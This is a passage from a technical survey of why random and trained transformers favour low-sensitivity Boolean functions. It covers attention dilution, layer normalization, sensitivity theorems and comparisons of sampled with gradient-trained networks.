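They also used untrained networks to predict the next symbol, and these random networks could complete sequences of low complexity. Any predictor is right exactly half of the time over all 1,024 sequences, so the advantage on simple sequences must be offset by worse guesses on complex ones.

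Goldblum and colleagues drew 100,000 sequences of length 100 from each of three sources: random GPT-2 models, pretrained GPT-2 models and the uniform distribution. Using a one-tailed t-test, they rejected the hypothesis that the models' sequences are on average at least as complex as uniform ones, with an extremely low p-value. The test establishes the direction of the difference but not its size. With samples this large, a gap of 2% of a standard deviation would be more than four standard errors.

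*Neural Redshift* reports a related experiment with the full vocabulary. The researchers drew GPT-2's weights from their default initial distribution, then had the network generate 100 tokens from one random token, always taking the token with the highest score. They measured the average LZ complexity of 1,000 such sequences. The default 12-layer network produced relatively simple sequences. By comparison, 100 tokens drawn uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 would all be different about nine times out of ten, making the sequence nearly incompressible.

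They then changed the network's components. Replacing the usual GELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU, with ReLU lowered the complexity, while tanh, sine and SELU units raised it. Gaussian units started low but rose above most of the others as the activations grew. A larger scaling factor in layer normalization raised complexity, and extra layers magnified all of these differences. The researchers had no explanation for the "shoulders" in the SELU, tanh and sine curves.

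The ordering agrees with their results on fully connected networks with two inputs, where layer normalization, residual connections and ReLU-like units lowered complexity, while large weights, depth and multiplications between internal signals raised it. Attention is a multiplication of this kind. On this account, random transformers have low complexity because GELU units, normalization and residual connections outweigh attention. Width had no effect in those fully connected networks, but the sensitivity of random transformers falls with width in the 2022 experiments. The discrepancy may come from attention, or from measuring sensitivity on bit strings rather than frequency on a plane.

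However, generated sequences are a poor substitute for a truth table, because a sequence shows only what the network does on inputs it produced itself. A model that repeats one token for 100 steps may do anything on other inputs. Repetition could also arise because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score candidates for the next one. Residual connections carry the current token's vector to the output, which raises that token's score. Neither experiment separates this effect from a general preference for simple functions.

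Goldblum and colleagues expect one architecture to suit many domains because data and networks share a preference for simplicity. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) dispute this. They found that transformers with nonlinear functions tuned to arithmetic and similar tasks learned those tasks much faster but rarely transferred to others. Their evidence concerns trained networks and does not affect the measurements on untrained ones.

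### Whether P(f) falls exponentially

None of these transformer studies plots the probability of individual Boolean functions against their complexity, although researchers have done this for fully connected networks. For transformers, the exponential fall in probability with complexity is inferred from the general upper bound and from histograms that lie at low complexity, neither of which measures it.

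Goldblum and colleagues made the closest measurement by counting the ten-symbol sequences that random transformers generate. They found that probability falls exponentially with complexity for individual sequences, instead of for averages. But they measured sequences instead of Boolean functions, their complexity measure captures only repetition, and their networks generate text instead of classifying strings.

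Counting how often each function appears would be feasible on very short strings. There are 65,536 Boolean functions on 4 bits, so under the uniform baseline each would appear about 150 times on average in 10 million draws, the number used in the PARITY search. This many samples could detect functions that are rarer than the baseline as well as more common ones, which is impossible on 7 bits. The samples would also provide estimates of the prior probabilities of the constants, dictators, MAJORITY-like functions and PARITY. LZ complexity is too coarse on 16-entry truth tables to fit a precise slope, so the result would be more informative about which functions attention favours than about the constant a in the bound.

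## Why attention and layer normalization favour low sensitivity

Attention in a transformer reduces the effect of flipping one input bit, because it averages over all positions and one bit among n usually supplies only about 1/n of the result. Layer normalization rescales each vector and can magnify a small difference, but it does so by a large factor only when the vector's entries are almost equal. Random weights almost never produce such vectors.

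### Averaging dilutes a single bit

If every attention score lies between −1 and 1, one of n positions can receive at most e²/n of the attention, or about 7.4/n. The exact maximum is 6.9% with 100 positions and 0.7% with 1,000. Flipping a bit changes the vector at its own position by a fixed amount, and the extra symbol, where the network reads its output, receives this change multiplied by the position's share of attention. The flip also changes the position's score, which slightly shifts the other shares, but their total shift is also of order 1/n. In the next layer, the flipped position still has a share of order 1/n, and every other position has changed by only about 1/n. Adding more layers increases the constant, but the change at the extra symbol remains of order 1/n.

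In a transformer without layer normalization, flipping one bit changes the output at any other position by at most a constant times 1/n. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces this established result to Hahn (2020) and Li and colleagues (2023).

The label depends only on the sign of the readout, so a small shift can change it only when the readout is close to zero. Flipping one bit shifts the readout by order 1/n. Because the readout has a fixed spread across random networks, the chance that this shift carries it across zero is also of order 1/n. With n bits to flip, the expected sensitivity is roughly constant, and normalized sensitivity falls as 1/n. This rough argument fits the stripped-down transformer with even attention, whose average sensitivity was about 0.37 at any length. It also explains the thin tail of the histograms. Within one network,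 the readout varies between random strings by only about 1/√n, so that range rarely includes zero. When it does, the function is fairly balanced and has an average sensitivity of order √n, like MAJORITY.

An LSTM has no comparable step. It applies its update once per bit, and a single flip can change the whole state.

The dilution depends on scores staying bounded as the string grows. In the dictator built earlier, the first bit has a score of 5, and its share of the attention falls from 95.5% on 7 bits to 60% on 100 bits, 13% on 1,000 and 1.5% on 10,000. The score would have to grow like log n to keep the share constant. At practical lengths a moderate score is enough to limit the dilution, so Hahn and Rofin regard the 1/n bound as too pessimistic for sparse functions.

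Position vectors that grow with input length can overcome the dilution. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) constructs a four-layer transformer that computes PARITY with ordinary softmax attention and no layer normalization, using position vectors whose size grows at most polynomially in the input length n. One layer is not enough, because a one-layer transformer has average sensitivity at most √n times a power of log n, whereas PARITY has average sensitivity n. MAJORITY's average sensitivity, about √n, is close to this upper bound.

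### How layer normalization restores a diluted signal

Layer normalization acts on the vector y at one position. With σ²(y) the variance of its entries, it computes

LayerNorm(y) = (y − mean(y)) / √(σ²(y) + ε)

The stabilizing constant ε prevents division by zero. The amplification factor is

N = 1 / √(σ²(y) + ε)

and it can never exceed 1/√ε. The implementation in *Power law graph attention* (2026) has ε = 10^-6, which caps the factor at 1,000, apart from a learned rescaling.

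As a toy example of what this does to a signal of size 1/n, suppose that earlier layers output the vector (1/n, −1/n) for strings with an even number of ones and (−1/n, 1/n) for strings with an odd number.

| Bits | Size of each entry | After normalization, ε = 0 | After normalization, ε = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.100 |
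| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.010 |

When ε is zero, layer normalization restores the parity signal to full strength at every length, but when ε is positive the signal fades once 1/n falls well below √ε. Hahn and Rofin note that Chiang and Cholak (2022) had already shown that layer normalization lets transformers represent PARITY as ε tends to zero.

To track the effect through several layers, Hahn and Rofin define a quantity called the blowup:

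Blowup(x) = product over layers of (1 + the largest N at any position)

If x′ is the string x with one bit flipped, the change that reaches position j in the last layer is at most

C × Blowup(x) × Blowup(x′) × (change at j + average change over all positions)

where both changes in the brackets are those after the first layer, before its normalization. The blowup enters twice because the network divides the vectors for x and x′ by different standard deviations. C depends on the weights and the architecture but not on the length.

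Averaging over all strings gives a trade-off between amplification and sensitivity. For a transformer with H attention heads that computes f,

C × E[Blowup(x)²] ≥ (average sensitivity of f) / √(n log n) − H/n

For PARITY with fixed weights, the mean squared blowup must therefore grow at least like √(n / log n). The average sensitivity of MAJORITY is too small to require any growth on average, but on nearly balanced strings about half of all flips change its output, and there the blowup must grow roughly like the fourth root of n. Dictator functions require no growth in the blowup.

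The bound does not depend on the size of the attention scores in the first layer. For most strings, the changes in one position's attention shares, summed over all n possible single-bit flips, are at most a constant multiple of log n. One exception is the all-zero string in a head that gives each one a score of log n and each zero a score of −log n. Flipping any bit of that string draws nearly all the attention to that bit, so all n flips matter. A typical string already has about n/2 ones sharing the attention, so adding another changes little.

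In later layers the size of the scores does matter, because C contains the factor exp(4D‖KᵀQ‖) for each layer after the first. Here D is the width and ‖KᵀQ‖ measures how strongly the key and query matrices can stretch a vector. For two layers, a width of 256 and a norm of only 1, this factor is e^1024, more than 10^444. The inequality gives a rate of growth, but C is so large that the inequality excludes nothing for strings of 100 bits.

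### Why random weights seldom amplify

A large amplification factor requires all D entries of a vector to be nearly equal. Kövér and colleagues calculate how rarely this happens. Just before normalization, the network adds D threshold terms to the vector. If each is uniform on [−ρ, ρ], then

P(standard deviation of the entries < η) ≤ (√D × η / ρ)^(D−1)

whatever the vector was before. The dangerous threshold terms lie in a thin cylinder around a line in D-dimensional space, and the cylinder takes up a tiny share of the cube from which they come.

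For D = 256 and ρ = 1, the chance that the amplification factor exceeds 32 at a given position on a given string is at most 2^-255. Even across all 2^100 strings of 100 bits, each with 101 positions, the chance that any position produces such a factor in a two-layer network is below 10^-44. The factor is usually below 2, because the threshold terms alone give the entries a standard deviation of about 0.58. A stabilizing constant of 10^-6 therefore hardly affects random networks of this size, and normalization does little to reverse the averaging.

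Hahn and Rofin use the same geometry to show that a small random change to a transformer's weights usually removes high sensitivity. Suppose the transformer's width D is more than 12 times its number of layers L. After a small random vector is added to its weights, its sensitivity at a given string of length n is, with high probability, at most a constant times n^(1/2 + 6L/D) × √(log n). For D = 256 and L = 2, the power of n is about 0.55, while PARITY needs a power of 1. They conclude that highly sensitive transformers occupy only a small volume of weight space, and offer this as the reason random transformers have low average sensitivity. The bound still allows sensitivity to grow like √n.

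### The 2026 theorem

Kövér and colleagues strengthen the result by considering individual strings instead of averages. They also use a stricter definition of computing a function, under which a transformer recognizes f with margin ξ if its readout is at least ξ wherever f is 1 and at most −ξ wherever f is 0. A string whose readout lies between −ξ and ξ has no label, and the transformer must meet this condition at every string length.

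When ε is positive, the blowup is at most (1 + 1/√ε)^L. The extra symbol never flips, so the influence bound reduces to a constant divided by n. Any two strings of equal length are connected by a chain of single flips, so the readout of a transformer that recognizes a non-constant function must jump by at least 2ξ at some flip. No flip can cause that jump once n is large enough that the bound is below 2ξ. At those lengths, a transformer either gives all strings of a given length the same label or leaves some unlabelled. A network that compares the number of ones with a cutoff leaves some unlabelled, but it still computes a non-constant function if only the sign of the readout counts.

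The same assumption limits how many functions a transformer can recognize at any one length. Two weight settings that recognize different functions must have readouts at least 2ξ apart on some string, so they cannot lie close together in weight space. The number of such separated points that fit in a bounded region does not grow with n, while the number of Boolean functions is 2^(2^n). This limit does not determine which functions are likely.

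When ε is zero, no fixed ceiling on the blowup exists, and the proof has to be probabilistic.

1. Fix a string x of n bits before drawing the weights, and choose a number ζ between 2L/(D−1) and 1.
2. At every layer and position, and for x and each of its n neighbours, the cylinder bound makes a standard deviation below n^(−ζ/(2L)) improbable. Adding up these probabilities gives at most a constant times n^(2−(D−1)ζ/(2L)).
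3. Outside these rare cases, the blowup is at most of order n^(ζ/2). The influence bound contains two blowups and a factor 1/n, so no flip changes the readout by more than a constant times n^(ζ−1).
4. For large n this is less than 2ξ. All neighbours of x then share its label, and x has sensitivity 0.
5. Summing the failure probabilities over many strings and over all lengths gives a finite total if the number of strings grows slowly enough. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, only finitely many lengths then fail.

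The result is that, with probability 1, a random transformer has at least

n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0 for all sufficiently large n. A function with fewer such strings at arbitrarily large lengths cannot be recognized by almost any transformer. This excludes PARITY, the parity of any fixed nonempty set of bits, and every dictator, none of which has a single string of sensitivity 0. The average sensitivity of a dictator is only 1, so an argument based on averages would have missed it.

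### How far the theorem reaches

For D = 256 and L = 2, the exponent is 58.75. On 100 bits, the bound would require about 10^117 strings of sensitivity 0, but only about 10^30 strings exist. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies only to sufficiently large n. For it to apply, n must at least be large enough that 2^n exceeds the bound.

| Width D | Layers L | Exponent | Shortest length at which the bound could hold |
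|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | −1.25 | any, but it promises less than one string |
| 64 | 2 | 10.75 | about 65 bits |
| 256 | 6 | 16.25 | about 110 bits |
| 256 | 2 | 58.75 | about 530 bits |
| 1,024 | 2 | 250.75 | about 2,880 bits |

These lengths are lower limits, and the true starting points are probably far greater, because the hidden constant contains the same exponential in the size of the key and query matrices. The networks that Kövér and colleagues sampled had widths between 16 and 1,024, and all read 100 bits. Those samples were strongly skewed towards sensitivity 0, which agrees with the direction of the theorem but is not an instance of it. The networks also had a small positive ε, so they fall under the first case, which has its own very large constant.

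The theorem also covers only some of the usual weight distributions. It holds for weights drawn uniformly from a bounded region, but the Gaussian version requires a variance of 1/(20M), where M is the number of weights. For one head, two layers and a width of 256, M is about 657,000 and the standard deviation is about 0.0003, more than 200 times smaller than under Xavier initialization. Kövér and colleagues believe the proof extends to the Xavier scale but have not shown it. The cylinder argument also relies on random threshold terms, so it does not cover networks whose thresholds start at exactly zero, though randomness in the other weights would probably have a similar effect.

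The weight settings that recognize a dictator at every length have probability zero, but the probability of recognizing it at any single length can be positive. As with convolutional networks, if one setting computes the function on all 2^n strings with a positive margin, slightly different settings compute it too, provided that no vector passed to layer normalization has a standard deviation of zero. For a prior over functions on n bits, the theorem therefore describes the limit as n grows, and P(f) for a dictator on 7 or 100 bits remains above zero.

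### Whether MAJORITY escapes

MAJORITY has exponentially many strings of sensitivity 0, so the counting theorem does not exclude it. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the set of weights that recognize it with a fixed margin has positive volume. In support, they report that trained transformers learn it on 100 bits.

The paper's Lemma 4.4 appears to contradict this conjecture. The paper does not make the following argument, which uses only its lemmas and definitions. If a string of odd length n has (n + 1)/2 ones, flipping any of them changes the majority, so the readout of a network that recognizes MAJORITY with margin ξ must change by at least 2ξ. The lemma applies to any string chosen before the weights, and its set of k flipped bits can be all n. For D = 256, L = 2 and ζ = 1/2, it implies that no flip changes the readout by more than a constant times 1/√n, except with probability at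 most a constant times n^-29.9.

Once n is large enough for that change to be below 2ξ, the probability of recognizing MAJORITY at length n is at most that failure probability, which tends to zero. A transformer is no more likely to recognize MAJORITY at all lengths than at any one length, so the probability that it does so at all lengths is zero. The argument works for every width above 4L + 1, because a suitable ζ then exists. It also applies to every other family of functions that is non-constant at infinitely many lengths. If the lemma is correct as stated, the conjecture is false under the paper's definition for all such widths, and almost every transformer with ε = 0 has the same limitation as one with a positive ε.

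The counting theorem doesn't capture this because it only guarantees that some strings have sensitivity 0, and MAJORITY has many of these. The lemma is stronger because it shows that any string picked in advance is insensitive with high probability. Random transformers can still have sensitive strings, but the weights determine which ones. In the stripped-down transformer, for example, they are the strings whose number of ones is next to a randomly placed cutoff.

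If only the sign of the readout counts, that model computes MAJORITY on n bits, for odd n, when its cutoff falls between (n − 1)/2 and (n + 1)/2. This happens with probability about 0.18/n, or about 1 in 550 on 101 bits. The probability is positive at each length, but a single network that succeeds at every length would need a cutoff at exactly half of the bits, which has probability zero. Successful training at 100 bits is consistent with this, because it tests only one length.

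### Saturated attention and circuits

With large weights, a head attends almost entirely to one position instead of averaging over many, so its low sensitivity has a different cause. Each position has one score if it holds a 0 and another if it holds a 1, and the head selects the position with the highest score. A flip affects the selection only if it hits the one selected position or raises another position's score above the current highest.

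A random string has, on average, at most one bit of the second kind. Flipping such a bit at position q gives a string in which q holds its higher-scoring bit and wins, so q has a bit of the second kind at most as often as it wins. The probabilities that each position wins add up to one. On average, therefore, at most two of the n bits matter in a random string of any length. This may be why random transformers had low sensitivity under both the wide weights of 2022 and the narrower ones of 2026, even though the two kinds of weights lead to very different attention.

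Several layers of such heads correspond to a fixed-depth Boolean circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that can take many inputs. A long-standing result in circuit theory is that the average sensitivity of these circuits is at most a power of log n if the number of gates grows only polynomially. They can compute dictators but neither PARITY nor MAJORITY on long strings. Under the averaging account, by contrast, a small share of random networks should compute functions that resemble MAJORITY. Comparing the tails of sensitivity profiles under large and small weights could test this difference, but nobody appears to have done so.

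The circuit account is weaker when several positions tie for the highest score. Attention then splits evenly among them, so a head can count and the circuit gains majority gates. Hahn and Rofin point out that PARITY is easy with such gates. A one counts as late if more than half of all ones appear at or before its position, and the number of ones is odd exactly when more than half of them are late. With three ones, the second and third are late, which is a majority. With four, only the third and fourth are late, which is exactly half. This takes two nested majorities, each contributing a sensitivity of about √n. Being in this class of circuits therefore does not explain why PARITY is rare in transformers. Random position vectors make exact ties improbable, so randomly drawn networks with large weights should be closer to the AND/OR case.

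Layer normalization does not remove these circuit limits as long as ε is fixed. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) notes that a finite lookup table can replace the operation when numbers have constant precision, and that fixed-depth threshold circuits can compute it when precision grows with length. But circuit classes only describe which functions a family of networks can compute as n grows, not how probable each function is. They also don't rule out PARITY on 5 bits, which has a small AND/OR circuit.

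### The kernel argument

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, approach the question through the kernel of a very wide random network, the covariance matrix used earlier for convolution. They show that for transformers with linear attention, which omits the softmax, the kernel on bit strings depends only on how many bits two strings share. A random function with such a kernel is a sum of parities over all subsets of the bits, each multiplied by an independent random coefficient. The variance of the coefficient depends only on the size k of the subset. Writing it as μ_k,

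μ_0 ≥ μ_2 ≥ μ_4 ≥ … and μ_1 ≥ μ_3 ≥ μ_5 ≥ …

A parity over k bits has sensitivity k, so smaller coefficients for larger subsets mean lower sensitivity. On 7 bits, the coefficient of the full PARITY has no more variance than that of any parity over one, three or five bits. Vasudeva and colleagues also prove the inequalities for the neural tangent kernel, which describes how very wide networks train. In that setting, a larger value means the network learns the corresponding parity faster.

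They call this a weak bias, and even the uniform baseline satisfies it. The inequalities allow all the variances to be equal, and a random function with equal variances has independent outputs on all strings, just like a random truth table. The inequalities do not compare odd sizes with even ones. Linear attention also lacks the step that makes attention weights add up to 1, and the averaging argument relies on that step to dilute the effect of a single bit.

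The result extends earlier work by Yang and Salman, who found the same ordering for fully connected networks. It therefore offers a reason why transformers and fully connected networks might both be biased towards simple functions, but not why transformers have lower sensitivity than LSTMs. The averaging argument is more useful for that comparison because it is based on an operation that transformers have and LSTMs lack.

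## Whether trained networks inherit the bias

In practice, researchers draw a network's weights once and adjust them step by step, rather than redrawing them until the network happens to fit the data. The prior P(f) therefore helps predict which functions trained networks learn only if this adjustment favours the same functions that repeated drawing would. The argument that it does combines exact results about random networks that fit the training data with empirical results about gradient training.

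### From the prior to a posterior

Suppose one draws weights many times and keeps only the networks that label every example in a training set S correctly. By Bayes' rule, a function f that fits S then appears with probability

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

and a function that does not fit S never appears. P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit, so it is the same for every f. Adding examples eliminates functions, but any two survivors keep the odds they had before training. The distribution P(f | S) is called the posterior.

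For example, the prior of the globally max-pooled convolutional network from the earlier calculation gives probability 1/4 to each constant function and 1/8 to each of AND, OR and their negations. If the training set labels the all-zero string 0 and the all-ones string 1, only AND and OR fit, each with posterior probability 1/2. Adding a third example that labels 1000000 as 1 leaves only OR. If the labels instead come from the dictator function that returns the first bit, 1000000 is labelled 1 and 0100000 is labelled 0. No function with nonzero prior probability fits both labels, so P(S) is zero.

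The prior matters most when many functions fit the data. There are 128 strings of 7 bits, so if 32 of them are labelled, 2^96 functions (about 8 × 10^28) still fit. If all 128 are labelled, only one function fits, and the prior no longer matters as long as it gives that function nonzero probability.

### Sampled and trained networks compared

Testing this empirically requires a second distribution, the probability that training from random weights ends at f. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) estimated it in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by training the same network thousands or even a million times, each time from new random weights. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, and variants such as Adam and Adagrad. They usually stopped at the first pass through the data with no training errors and discarded runs that never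 reached zero errors.

They identified a function by its labels on a small test set. With 100 test images and two classes, there are 2^100 possible functions (about 1.3 × 10^30). For the posterior, they used the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide networks. They could sample from it directly with squared-error loss, but cross-entropy loss, the more common choice for classification, required a further approximation that tended to underestimate probabilities.

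The table gives their results for squared-error loss. The last two columns show how much of each distribution falls on functions that both methods found.

| Network and data | Training examples | Error, trained | Error, sampled | Overlap, share of trained | Overlap, share of sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10,000 | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Convolutional with max pooling, Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 2.01% | 2.00% | over 99% | over 99% |
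| LSTM, film reviews (IMDb) | 45,000 | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Fully connected, radar data (Ionosphere) | 301 | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Fully connected, MNIST with 20% of labels randomized | 10,000 | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

In the first row, a few tens of functions make up 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two estimates for a given function usually agree to within a factor of ten. That is close compared with the range of possible values, since the average function that fits the training data has a probability of about 10^-30.

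The agreement rests on fewer independent facts than the plot of hundreds of functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images are almost independent, so multiplying the error rates of single images reproduces the probability of a whole function. The hundred error rates, most of them very small, determine the probabilities of all the functions. Agreement on the common functions is therefore agreement about which few images are hard and how often the network gets them wrong.

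The convolutional row is a weak test for a different reason. Both methods found the same function more than 99% of the time, which leaves little else to compare. The experiments with cross-entropy loss and Adam are more informative about pooling. On Fashion-MNIST, a network with one convolutional layer of 32 filters had an error of 2.25%, compared with 2.11% for a fully connected network. Adding max pooling over 2 × 2 windows lowered the convolutional network's error to 1.96%. The most likely function makes one error, and pooling raised its probability both in the estimated posterior and among trained networks. This pooling is local and followed by a flattened layer, so the network lacks the exact symmetry that rules out dictators under global pooling.

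The LSTM evidence is the least precise. The researchers trained only 2,200 networks for the row in the table and drew 26,000 samples from the Gaussian process, so each method probably missed many functions by chance. They also trained 10,000 LSTMs with Adam and cross-entropy loss and found a reasonable correlation, but only after multiplying the approximate posterior probabilities by 1.15 × 10^5. The data are therefore better evidence for how the functions rank by probability than for the probabilities themselves.

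### The test on 7 bits

Mingard and colleagues ran one experiment on Boolean functions without the infinite-width approximation. They took the 7-bit fully connected network that Valle Pérez and colleagues had sampled, chose a target function and fixed 32 of the 128 strings as the training set. They then drew the weights 10^10 times, kept every network that labelled all 32 strings correctly, and compared the functions of these networks with those of networks trained by SGD.

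The two sets of probabilities correlated and had similar orders of magnitude for every target. With cross-entropy loss, SGD favoured the most likely function more, by about a factor of two. Because that function dominates the distribution, this can noticeably change the average test error.

The targets had to be simple. There are 2^32 ways to label 32 strings, so the average labelling has probability 2^-32, and 10^10 draws would produce only about two networks that fit it. The researchers therefore chose targets that random networks compute often. The three with reported results have LZ complexities of 28, 28 and 35, compared with 70 for MAJORITY and 91 for PARITY. The agreement is established for functions that the prior already favours, and no similar result exists for PARITY.

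### Why training might follow the prior, and when it does not

Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation. Each function that fits the data occupies some volume of weight space and has a basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. If volumes differ by tens of orders of magnitude, functions with larger volumes probably have larger basins, whatever the optimizer's details. If volumes are similar, those details can affect basin size more than volume does.

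This account predicts poor agreement when the posterior is only weakly biased, and two experiments fit the prediction. With 20% of the MNIST labels randomized, SGD still found almost all the functions with high posterior probability, but three quarters of its runs ended on functions that sampling never produced. Its error was more than twice as high. With only 1,000 clean training examples, about 40% of the Adagrad runs ended on functions that appeared in the Gaussian-process sample. With 5,000 or more, the two methods found largely the same functions.

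The optimizer also matters within the region of good agreement. On MNIST with cross-entropy loss, the fully connected network trained by Adam had an error of 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512, although the posterior is the same in both cases. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order, which is fair on a scale of thirty orders of magnitude. But for someone choosing between two architectures with errors of 1.96% and 2.25%, they are as large as the difference between the architectures.

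This study did not include transformers. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite its results to suggest that trained transformers could be biased toward functions of low sensitivity, since random ones mostly compute such functions. This inference depends on the agreement between sampling and training carrying over to attention. A direct test on 4-bit inputs would take little compute. With 8 of the 16 strings as training data, on average about 39,000 of 10 million random transformers would fit a given labelling, enough to compare their functions with those of trained networks.

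### Bounds for random networks that fit the data

If training resembles sampling, bounds on the error of sampled networks are relevant to trained networks. The PAC-Bayes bound given earlier for convolutional networks depends on P(S). When a function f* produced the labels, P(S) is at least P(f*) because f* fits its own labels, so the bound still holds with P(f*) in place of P(S).

MAJORITY on 7 bits has a prior probability of about 4.5% in the average-pooled convolutional network. With 100 random examples, the upper bound on the error is 11% at 95% confidence. Under the uniform baseline, its prior probability is 2^-128 and the bound is 62%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from random guessing.

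Later work estimates ln(1/P(f*)) explicitly. Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) consider labels that a small "teacher" network could have produced. A much larger random network computes the same function if the few weights that matter take suitable values and the others do not interfere. If k weights matter and each can take Q values, they contribute roughly k ln Q to ln(1/P(f*)), however many weights the large network has. For 50 relevant weights with 256 values each, this contribution is about 277, and an error of 10% needs about 2,700 examples, ignoring the contribution from silencing the other weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2025) gave a short PAC-Bayes proof of this kind of result. These theorems concern random networks conditioned on fitting the data, so they apply to gradient training only as far as the comparison above holds.

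### Sensitivity after training on random labels

Bhattamishra and colleagues measured the sensitivity of trained networks directly. They drew 1,000 random strings of 40 bits, gave each a random label, and trained transformers and LSTMs with similar numbers of weights until they made no training errors. All networks started from Xavier normal weights, with threshold terms set to zero. They repeated this on 20 datasets, with 100 runs of each architecture, and estimated sensitivity after every pass through the data.

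Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, and the transformers ended at much lower values than the LSTMs. In a separate set of 1,500 trained networks per architecture, spread over 15 datasets, transformers consistently had lower sensitivity.

With random labels, the data hardly constrain the sensitivity, so this is a clean measure of the networks' bias. There are about 1.1 × 10^12 strings of 40 bits, so a sample of 1,000 almost never contains two neighbours. A function that gives 1 only on the 500 or so training strings labelled 1 fits the data and has a normalized sensitivity of about 10^-9. PARITY, corrected on the 500 or so training strings where it disagrees with the labels, also fits the data and has a normalized sensitivity just below 1. Where a trained network's sensitivity falls between these extremes depends on its design and training.

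The experiment shows that trained transformers and LSTMs differ in the same direction as untrained ones, but they may not have inherited the bias from the prior. It leaves open whether the posterior or the path of training is responsible. There are 2^1000 ways to label the strings, so under any prior the average labelling has a probability of 2^-1000, or about 10^-301. A typical random transformer gives one label to nearly all random strings and could not fit labels that split evenly. The histograms of untrained networks therefore describe functions that the training data rule out, and the networks that do fit are too rare to sample. Sampled and trained fully connected networks also differed most under label noise.

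Sensitivity can also fall during training. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, a task on which networks memorize the training examples first and answer new ones correctly only much later, which is known as grokking. Test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 9,800, but sensitivity to noise in the number embeddings began to fall smoothly at epoch 3,000. A network that has memorized its data can apparently move towards less sensitive functions while its training accuracy stays the same.

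### Trained sensitivity profiles

Kövér and colleagues (2026) report that the sensitivity profile stays skewed towards zero after training, and that transformers reliably learn MAJORITY. They conclude that the bias at initialization limits which functions gradient training can reach.

How strongly a persistent skew suggests an inherited bias depends on the target. Most strings have sensitivity 0 under MAJORITY, so a network that has learned it must have a skewed profile, whatever its prior. If a transformer trained on PARITY or on FIRST, the dictator that copies the first bit, still has strings of sensitivity 0, it has not computed its target exactly. The error on FIRST could be small on average, because a function can agree with FIRST on nearly all strings and still have some of sensitivity 0.

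Their theorem does not rule out FIRST at any single length, and Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers that learned dictator functions on strings of hundreds of bits.

### Images and text

Vasudeva and colleagues extended the measure beyond bit strings. They add Gaussian noise to one token at a time (an image patch or the embedding of a piece of a word) and record how often the predicted label changes. The average over tokens and examples is between 0 and 1, like the normalized sensitivity. They measure it on the training set to compare the functions that networks learn from the same data. The table gives the values at the end of training, and the ImageNet networks are pretrained.

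| Data | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.0014 and 0.0050 | 0.0827 (ResNet-18), 0.0829 (ConvMixer), 0.3673 (DenseNet-121) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.0098 | 0.0453 (convolutional), 0.0505 and 0.0559 (fully connected) |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.0191 | 0.0342 (ConvNext) |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.002 | 0.15 (LSTM) |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.03 | 0.09 (LSTM) |

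The transformer has the lowest value in every row. On CIFAR-10 the networks had similar training accuracy, so the transformers did not have low sensitivity merely because they had learned less. ConvMixer cuts images into patches as transformers do but uses convolution instead of attention. Its sensitivity is close to that of an ordinary convolutional network, so the patches do not explain the transformers' lower sensitivity.

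The gap is a factor of 1.8 between the two pretrained ImageNet networks but 4.4 between the two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Architecture family is only one of several influences on the gap. On the language tasks, the researchers matched the number of layers, which does not guarantee that two networks fit the data equally well.

The LSTMs reacted most to noise in the last tokens of a text, while the transformers reacted about equally to noise at most positions. This agrees with the calculation for random LSTMs with small weights, where the effect of a flipped bit shrinks with each further step. The LSTMs also had higher sensitivity than the transformers before training.

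Vasudeva and colleagues tested whether the preference is for low sensitivity or for sparse functions, using synthetic sequences in which two rules predict the label perfectly. One rule depends on a single tell-tale token, and the other takes a vote among many common tokens. In the first version, the tell-tale token appears three times and the vote is decided by one token. Replacing any one token leaves the first rule's answer unchanged but can overturn the vote, so the first rule has a sensitivity of 0 and the second 0.29. In the second version, the tell-tale token appears once and the vote has a margin of seven, which gives the first rule a sensitivity of 0.03 and the second 0.

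A one-layer attention network learned the tell-tale rule in the first version and the vote in the second. When the researchers swapped the tell-tale token for the opposite one at test time, accuracy fell to zero in the first version and stayed high in the second. The network therefore learned the low-sensitivity rule even where a sparser rule was available. However, the evidence for a low-sensitivity rule also occurs repeatedly in each sequence here, which probably gives gradient descent a stronger signal. The experiment does not show whether the network learned the rule because of its low sensitivity or because of this stronger signal.

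### The negative result on sentiment

Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find the same pattern on sentiment classification, and they list this among the results that do not support their hypothesis. They trained one- and two-layer transformers and LSTMs to classify texts as positive or negative, using 67,349 examples from SST, which consists of film-review sentences, and 22,156 full reviews from IMDb. They measured how often replacing one word with a random word changes the label, how much it changes the output probabilities, and how often adding noise to a word's embedding changes the label.

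Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures on all three measures, as it had for random labels. But the transformers did not end with lower sensitivity than the LSTMs.

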